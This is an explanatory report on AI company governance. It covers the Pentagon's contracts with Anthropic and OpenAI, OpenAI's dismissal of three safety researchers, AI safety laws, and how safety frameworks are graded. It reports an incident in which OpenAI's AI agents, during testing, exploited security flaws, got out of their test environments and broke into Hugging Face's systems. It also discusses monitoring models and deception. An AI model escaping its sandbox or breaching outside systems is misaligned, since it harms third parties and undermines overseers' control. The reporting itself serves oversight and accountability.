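| How the company could detect a breach | It could not see the military's prompts | Its own filters, and cleared staff working with the military |

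Lin's findings support OpenAI on the facts, because Anthropic could not monitor or block forbidden uses. Although Anthropic had the firmer promise, OpenAI claimed to be better able to notice a breach. One person who spoke to Axios for *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called this kind of oversight "the whole game" and thought it mattered more than the terms.

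But outsiders can't easily judge OpenAI's oversight, because the government blacked out that section of the contract before releasing it. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won the work Anthropic lost. OpenAI's argument that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself is only partly convincing. It holds for a drone that has lost its connection, but not obviously for one that receives its targets over a network.

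The Intercept's documents raise another doubt, because one version of OpenAI's contract called for special military models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft whose wording it had rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the Pentagon backs it, but neither has released the final text. At the least, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted a model with fewer built-in refusals as well as a contract with fewer limits.

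### How OpenAI reached its decision

Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". He also conceded that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. OpenAI had to amend a central clause three days after signing, which supports his assessment. With another week, OpenAI might have secured the better surveillance wording before the announcement, although it would have had less influence if the Pentagon had signed with another company first.

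OpenAI did not say in its announcement who inside the company approved the agreement, or whether its board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed it. That committee can halt a release on safety grounds, but it isn't clear that its powers cover which customers may use a model and for what. OpenAI also did not mention consulting employees. Axios had reported on 19 February that AI companies might fear a revolt by their engineers like the one at Google over Project Maven.

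Some of the strongest public comments from AI workers were about the government's punishment of Anthropic. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage the people who best understand the technology from debating its dangers. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation. It asked the government to offer other companies the same terms and to resolve the dispute with Anthropic.

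Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, criticised the arrangement for a different reason. She told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions about warfare, including those about safeguards, that are ultimately the state's responsibility. Her objection applies to Anthropic's limits as well as OpenAI's.

### Who should decide what the military may do

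The Pentagon made a similar argument with a very different aim. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither chose Amodei. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

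If that was so, accepting Anthropic's limits would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon. Its better argument was that "mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, and a commander would not want to discover during an operation that a supplier drew the line somewhere else. Anthropic's policy did not say who settles a disagreement, which made this concern more reasonable.

Amodei claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic sells, and did not dispute that the government makes military decisions. Lin noted that the government was always free to buy elsewhere. "The correct response is to just cancel the contract and walk away," the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said in the guide to the dispute.

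The democratic argument would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, because a few companies could then block a lawful policy that voters had supported. It was weaker in February 2026, since Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. This is mostly a technical judgement, which the developer is well placed to make, and it need not be permanent. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

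On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Many people would say that Congress should make that political judgement, but Congress can take years to act, and a company that supplies the technology in the meantime also makes a political choice. The purchased-data example makes Anthropic's argument fairly convincing, particularly since the Pentagon within days accepted a limit on such data in OpenAI's contract.

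Another objection is that Amodei was risking other people's money. Managers who turn down lawful business because of their own values may be imposing those values on shareholders who don't share them, and some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures. Anthropic can answer this objection better than most companies could, because it is a public benefit corporation and its military terms already included the limits before the dispute. An ordinary company could still defend the weapons limit on commercial grounds, because selling a product for a task it cannot do reliably is bad business. The surveillance limit would be harder to justify that way, except perhaps by arguing that customers and employees would leave without it.

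### Why Anthropic's limits held

Anthropic kept its limits through a deadline, a government-wide ban and the loss of its Pentagon work. There are several possible explanations, and some are better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic had written its limits down beforehand. It was refusing to change an existing term, which is easier than introducing a new one under pressure. The history also helped in court. Lin observed that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. That made it hard for the government to argue that the same limits had become a security threat. OpenAI had no such history in classified work, and in 2024 it had removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" use from its public terms.

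There is also good evidence that having only two limits helped. Anthropic conceded most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, so it could show flexibility without giving up the two it cared about most. It is less clear how much the limits' precision mattered. They were more specific than a promise to be responsible, and Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets with no human involved. But he and Michael were still exchanging wording after three months, which suggests the boundaries were not settled.

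Amodei's support was clearly important, since he negotiated personally and signed the refusal. He had also defended the limits in an essay and a newspaper interview before Hegseth set the deadline, which would have made a retreat embarrassing. This resembles the tactic Schelling described of committing publicly so that it is harder to back down, but in this case the publicity also made the consequences worse for Anthropic. Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's conduct "through the press", and Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

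Relying on Amodei's support is also a weakness. It is not publicly clear whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have had to approve a change to the military usage policy. If Amodei could have dropped the limits himself, they held because he chose to keep them, and a different chief executive might have agreed to the Pentagon's demand. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which shows that a written commitment alone was not enough.

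The hardest explanation to assess is that Anthropic could afford to refuse. It could bear losing a contract worth at most $200 million over two years, since by Amodei's account it had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But Hegseth had threatened the wider designation two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew it was risking billions. The company kept growing and went public in November, but Lin had suspended the most damaging measures within a month, so this doesn't show that refusing cost little. A smaller company, or one whose request for a quick injunction had failed, might not have been able to wait for a ruling.

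Anthropic's refusal had less effect on what the Pentagon could do. By 1 May the department had classified agreements with eight other companies, including Google, whose terms allow any lawful government purpose. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data is the clearest sign of a wider effect. It came four days after Amodei raised the issue publicly, though OpenAI has not said that he prompted it. It is unclear whether the other suppliers obtained anything similar. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

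## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI was in a dispute with three safety researchers it had dismissed for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside evaluators was part of their jobs. This dispute was about what employees may tell people outside the company, whereas the Pentagon dispute was about what a customer may do with a model.

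During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit testing organisation, to investigate.

The escalation path therefore extended outside the company. OpenAI wanted outsiders to find out what had gone wrong, which they could do only if employees shared information the company normally keeps secret. Someone had to decide how much to tell them, one document at a time.

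### Warnings before the break-in

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the emails and describes them in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to the article's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

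It isn't clear which executives received the emails. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article, reports that employees told the paper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. It also reports that a company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

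The two employees raised their concern with people who had the authority to act on it. But the employees had only the right to give input, and the executives who answered them were trying to meet a release date. No public rule required those executives to investigate the concern or to record why they were going ahead. It is unclear whether either employee took the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release.

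The employees had warned about a real weakness, since OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. But nobody has published the emails, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra monitoring the employees wanted would have covered that test.

OpenAI had other warnings. In August, when the company published its technical account of the breach, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the weeks before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. Independent security researchers also told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, the company's source code and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first brushed them off. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. The two accounts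 are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI fixed the flaws while telling the researchers little.

### What OpenAI promised outside assessors

On 12 September, after the break-in, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to its systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge shortly before.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for this work, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its collaboration with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. Much of the assessors' work would concern *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. A safety case has to state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the risk that remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether the team kept to the conditions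 in the safety case, and whether the training methods reward deception. They would also try to break OpenAI's safeguards and test how its agents interact with access controls and isolation under realistic conditions.

Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. In return, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions.

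Both conditions have a good purpose. A report that describes an open security hole helps attackers, and a company will show outsiders less if it expects them to publish its trade secrets. But a company can also use a right to request redactions to hide embarrassing findings, so it matters a lot who settles disagreements about redactions.

OpenAI had described its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers in an earlier post on external testing. Such terms cover what an assessor may see and publish, but an employee who gets a question from an assessor needs to know which documents they may send and who has to agree first. By the researchers' account, OpenAI was still working out its internal policies on this during the Hugging Face investigation.

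### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, nine days after OpenAI published its principles. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals the same day and said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the SSC, the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a Mission Advisory Council.

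OpenAI responded on 9 October, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

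The three researchers describe quite different situations.

**Tomek Korbak** was METR's technical contact for the investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he and his colleagues say he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, when "internal policies were being developed in real time".

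**Mikita Balesni** had also worked on the investigation, but the letter defends him over a different project. That project was an attempt to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch bad behaviour. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

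**Jasmine Wang** managed work on safety cases. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

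### How far the accounts conflict

OpenAI announced all three dismissals together and gave one explanation for them, but Wang's case does not seem to involve outside evaluators. Her account should be the easiest to check, because the requests to IT and the message to the executive would have left records. If the records match her account, dismissing her was harsh, and other employees would learn that reporting their own mistakes is risky. But OpenAI alleges several violations, so the email may not be its whole case against her.

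In the other two cases, OpenAI and the researchers could both be telling the truth. The company may have had a clear general policy against sharing sensitive information but no settled rule on what employees could tell METR. An employee could then have broken the policy while doing what everyone on the investigation considered normal. This would fit the researchers' statement that they did not *believe* they had gone beyond their jobs.

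Balesni says in his defence that he took out sensitive details. This suggests he was acting in good faith, but it also means he was deciding for himself which details were sensitive, and OpenAI may have thought that was someone else's decision. He understood that senior people supported the project, but supporting a project is different from approving a particular document. However, he says he discussed the work with board members and executives throughout, which would have given them opportunities to tell him to stop or to send his drafts to someone for approval.

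Two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because people on that investigation also had the most opportunities to share something they shouldn't have.

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policies they allegedly broke, or whether any harm resulted. The researchers have not published their messages to outsiders, the policies they say they followed, or the names of the senior people they say supported the work. They may still owe OpenAI confidentiality on some of this. They deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor, and say they don't know who was. They mention a rumour about "a shared board-level memo", which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

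OpenAI has some reason for its silence, since employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal and describing a leak can repeat it. But its remaining safety staff need to know what the three did wrong to avoid doing the same. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said where the line is.

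It is impossible to judge from this whether the dismissals were justified. But the rules for talking to METR were probably unclear when Korbak was doing so, because OpenAI had never run an investigation like this one and has not published any rules that applied to it.

### What the researchers asked for

The researchers ended their letter with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending those partnerships or narrowing the auditors' access.
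2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
3. It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts.

Under the last of these, they asked OpenAI to publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". They also wanted the letter shared widely among staff.

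The request for clear rules is the smallest of these and perhaps the most useful, because OpenAI could agree to it without conceding anything about the dismissals. The recommendation on monitoring would restrict OpenAI far more, since it could rule out some ways of building more capable models.

It isn't publicly clear whether any of the three bodies replied, or whether any official inquiry has examined the dismissals. The SSC was the most promising of the three because it belongs to the nonprofit's board, whereas OpenAI's leadership chooses the SAG's members. But the SSC's written powers cover safety and security measures, and OpenAI could argue that dismissing an employee is a personnel matter, even if the employee's job was to talk to the evaluators.

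Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, saw the dismissals as evidence against relying on the industry to supervise itself. He made this case in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), three days after OpenAI's statement. Whistleblower laws may not solve the problem, because an employee who answers an invited evaluator's technical questions isn't obviously making a complaint.

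### Robinson's resignation

Another OpenAI safety employee, David Robinson, made a broader criticism in the same week. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg covered his resignation under the headline *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

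Robinson mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's term for releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages from a TechCrunch report, which did not connect his resignation to the dismissals. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

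Learning from failures works fairly well if a company can reverse them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI could not undo a break-in at another company in the same way. Robinson had also seen many launches from the inside, so his description of the pace deserves some weight.

If he is right that the culture is the problem, better rules on talking to evaluators will achieve less than the three researchers hope. The two employees who wrote to executives before July seem to have found the right people easily, but the executives cared more about the schedule. Rules can still affect how a company behaves under time pressure, for example by requiring an executive who rejects a warning to give the board a written reason.

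### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. So OpenAI's work with METR continued, although the researchers had feared that the dismissals would end it.

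They had also feared that auditors would get much narrower access, and this fear proved more accurate. Transluce, which is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

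OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilot was happening at all, and with credible partners, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Nothing public shows that the dismissals caused the narrower terms, and a company that had just had a serious security failure might have been cautious about access anyway.

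The agreements do settle some of the questions that caused trouble in the summer. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and has explained how they may deal with employees:

- They may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance.
- If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. They can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.
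- They may not publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so publicly.

An employee on the approved list is much better protected than Korbak was, because nobody can later dispute that they were allowed to talk to Apollo. The confirmation rule is also reasonable, because it stops an assessor from publishing rumors as findings, and OpenAI can't block a finding without its refusal becoming visible.

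The requirement to involve OpenAI is more worrying. Suppose the two employees who warned executives before July had wanted to tell an outside assessor that nobody had acted on their emails. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have found out before they could explain the problem, unless they were on the approved list. After the October dismissals, many people in that position would probably keep quiet.

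Transluce's agreement has the clearest escalation path. If OpenAI refuses access or demands a redaction, Transluce can raise the disagreement with its contact person, then with OpenAI's executives, and then with the board's SSC, or go directly to the SSC. The committee will receive the unredacted report, even though Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has not published a comparable route to the board for employees in disputes about confidential material.

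### What employees need in writing

Before an employee sends anything to an outside evaluator, they should be able to look up what they may share, with whom, and who approves it. The table shows one way to answer the questions the 2026 dispute left open.

| An employee's question | What was unclear in 2026 | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What may I share? | Whether removing sensitive details was enough | Three lists: material that staff may share freely, material that needs approval, and material that never leaves, such as details of unfixed security flaws |
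| With whom? | Whether approval to work with an organisation covered everyone there | Named people at the evaluator who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Who approves it? | Whether support from senior colleagues counted as approval | One named person, with a deputy, who answers in writing within one working day |
| What if the policy changes? | Whether OpenAI judged earlier conduct by later rules | Dated versions, with each message judged by the version in force when the employee sent it |
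| What if I make a mistake? | Whether reporting it promptly would help | Correction first for an honest mistake, and written reasons and an independent review before any dismissal |

The choice of approver matters most. A head of security would tend to refuse, because they would be blamed for a leak but get little credit for a good investigation. The person running the investigation would tend to approve too readily. It probably still makes sense for that person to decide, with security and legal staff having a right to give input and a veto reserved for material on the "never" list. An evaluator who thinks the company is withholding too much could then appeal to the SSC, as Transluce can.

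The deadline is nearly as important. People investigating a recent break-in may need an answer the same afternoon, and if approval takes a week, people will start using their own judgement. The rule could treat no reply within one working day as approval for ordinary technical material, but it should treat no reply as refusal for anything more sensitive.

A company can name the person who decides before it knows what the questions will be. If Korbak had been able to send each doubtful document to one approver, OpenAI would now have a record showing either that he had permission or that he never asked. OpenAI can fairly argue that nobody could have written the detailed lists before July, because no one had run such an investigation, but the same argument also defends employees who had to improvise.

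An employee who thinks the company is hiding something from the evaluator can't rely on an approver, who may be the one hiding it. The rules could therefore let any employee tell the evaluator, in confidence, which document or test result to request, without sharing its contents. The evaluator would then request it through the normal channel, and the company would have to provide it or refuse on the record.

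## What the law requires and what outside assessments have found

The researchers OpenAI dismissed asked the company to set out clearly how staff may raise concerns. Lawmakers have begun to require every large AI developer to have some rules of this kind. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union also imposes binding duties and has a code of practice that explains how to meet them.

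These laws mostly require a company to write down how it manages severe risks and then follow what it wrote. None of them specifies who should make the final decision on a release. A lot therefore depends on how good the company's own rules are, and several groups have graded them.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic risks*, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. Developers can show they meet these duties by signing the code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that satisfies the code's criteria.

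The code's eighth commitment covers responsibility inside the company. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company that signs must decide and document who will assess whether its processes for finding, reducing and monitoring systemic risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. This gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's board needed in 2023. But the company chooses the assessor, and the results have an effect only if the directors act on them.

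The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2025 and let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The Commission does not seem to have fined a developer under them by December 2026, but it had held that power for only four months.

### California's law and its imitators

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework and to review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The framework must describe the company's internal governance, and it also covers models that only the company's staff use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework.

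Before 2026, a company that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment. California can now fine it, which makes published promises more reliable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can fine a company for taking three days to answer a safety report if it committed to answering every report within two, but a violation would be very hard to prove if the company had only committed to answering "as appropriate".

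Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged it less comprehensive than the policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves the same legal purpose. It isn't clear whether California could fine either company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework.

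According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets AI companies design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise, and relies on government bodies to check their claims. California still has to settle basic questions about the checking, such as how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency agency within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly. They also send regulators quarterly summaries, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as part of a continuous feedback loop. That loop will only work if somebody at the agency can tell when a summary is missing something, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in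 AI* warned that the state government had barely any AI expertise.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. The law covers catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that leaving out such an incident was a mistake. As of December 2026, California does not seem to have fined anyone under SB 53.

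New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely. The bill the legislature originally passed required independent audits. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

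Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires an independent third party to check each year, starting in January 2028, whether a large developer has followed its own framework. A vague framework will make this audit easy to pass. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could discover that staff had skipped a procedure, which readers of the published framework could not.

| Law | In force | Main duties on internal decisions | Maximum fine |
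|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Assign someone to assess risk management and report to the board | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
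| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European fine is much larger than the American ones. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million. The American fines are small enough that a company could treat one as a cost of launching on time, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably harm the company more than the fine.

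### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 comes closest of these laws to prescribing an escalation path. A large developer must give its safety staff a way to report a serious danger or a violation anonymously, and must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. Anthropic's quarterly report to its board fits this pattern. The monthly updates are an improvement on channels like Microsoft's, where an employee may never hear what happened.

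The whistleblower protection is narrow, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices that a filter is off may not qualify.

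The law also lets employees report a concern only if they believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. They can't report it to an outside evaluator such as METR, so SB 53 may do little for the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

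Most of the other disputes covered so far would also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Flattering chatbots, romantic chats with children and recorded phone calls can all do serious harm without meeting that definition. If a company built its reporting channel only to satisfy SB 53, the channel wouldn't have to cover any of them.

Illinois's law adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also forbids rules, policies and contracts that stop employees from reporting or punish them for it (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

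### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of companies' written frameworks. In December 2025, it scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention it, and 100% means that the framework could hardly be better. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

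Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks on each governance criterion would score 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. This is the widest gap of any area in the study. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything.

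| What the framework should provide | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each key risk | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of the 12 score 25% or less |
| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | Only xAI and Cohere score as low as 10% |
| Escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Five score 10% or less |
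| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score 0% |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven score 10% or less |
| Board-level risk oversight | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score 0% |
| A culture of speaking up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25% |

Companies are fairly good at describing how they make release decisions but much worse at providing anyone to check the people who make them. The escalation scores need careful reading because they mainly measure plans for responding to an incident. NVIDIA scored well partly because it promises regular safety drills. Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation count towards a separate score for speaking up.

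The study acknowledges that its scores measure text, so a company with good habits but a short document will score lower than one with a detailed document that nobody follows. It also checks whether a process exists on paper, not whether the process is any good. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scores highest or joint highest in several rows of the table. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether G42's were generous.

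OpenAI scored only 25% for speaking up because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation, and ten months later it was in a public dispute with three dismissed safety researchers. But Anthropic scored 90%, and its bioweapons filters for contractors were off for 11 months. It would take many more than two examples to establish whether the scores predict anything.

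Comparing versions of the same framework is more informative. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils that might review safety decisions. The third version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind may still use the same councils, but outsiders and new employees can no longer tell from the framework which bodies might review these decisions. xAI's revision changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. SaferAI found no clear justification for either company's changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it withdrew its promise to pause.

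### Grades that also consider conduct

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses broader evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected news reports, company documents, test results and answers to its own survey. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas.

No company got higher than a C+ overall. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

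Assessments that consider companies' conduct can reach different results from those that consider only their written commitments. xAI scored 75% in the SaferAI study for what its framework promised whistleblowers, but it failed the Index's governance section, which also looks at company structure and reporting culture. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

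Among the whistleblowing policies assessed, the better ones offer several channels, allow anonymous reports and cover breaches of the safety framework. But they tend to be weak on how the company investigates a report and who checks that the system works, so employees have little idea what will happen to a concern they raise. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on those points.

The reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would give the group a veto, where it now has only a right to give input, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and could choose people who are unlikely to use it. The reviewers also recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

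Readers can't reconstruct the Index's grades from the evidence, as they can with the SaferAI scores, because each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute averaged their grades. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The institute also organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed it. The overall grade therefore partly reflects agreement with the institute's campaign, though this indicator doesn't affect the governance grade.

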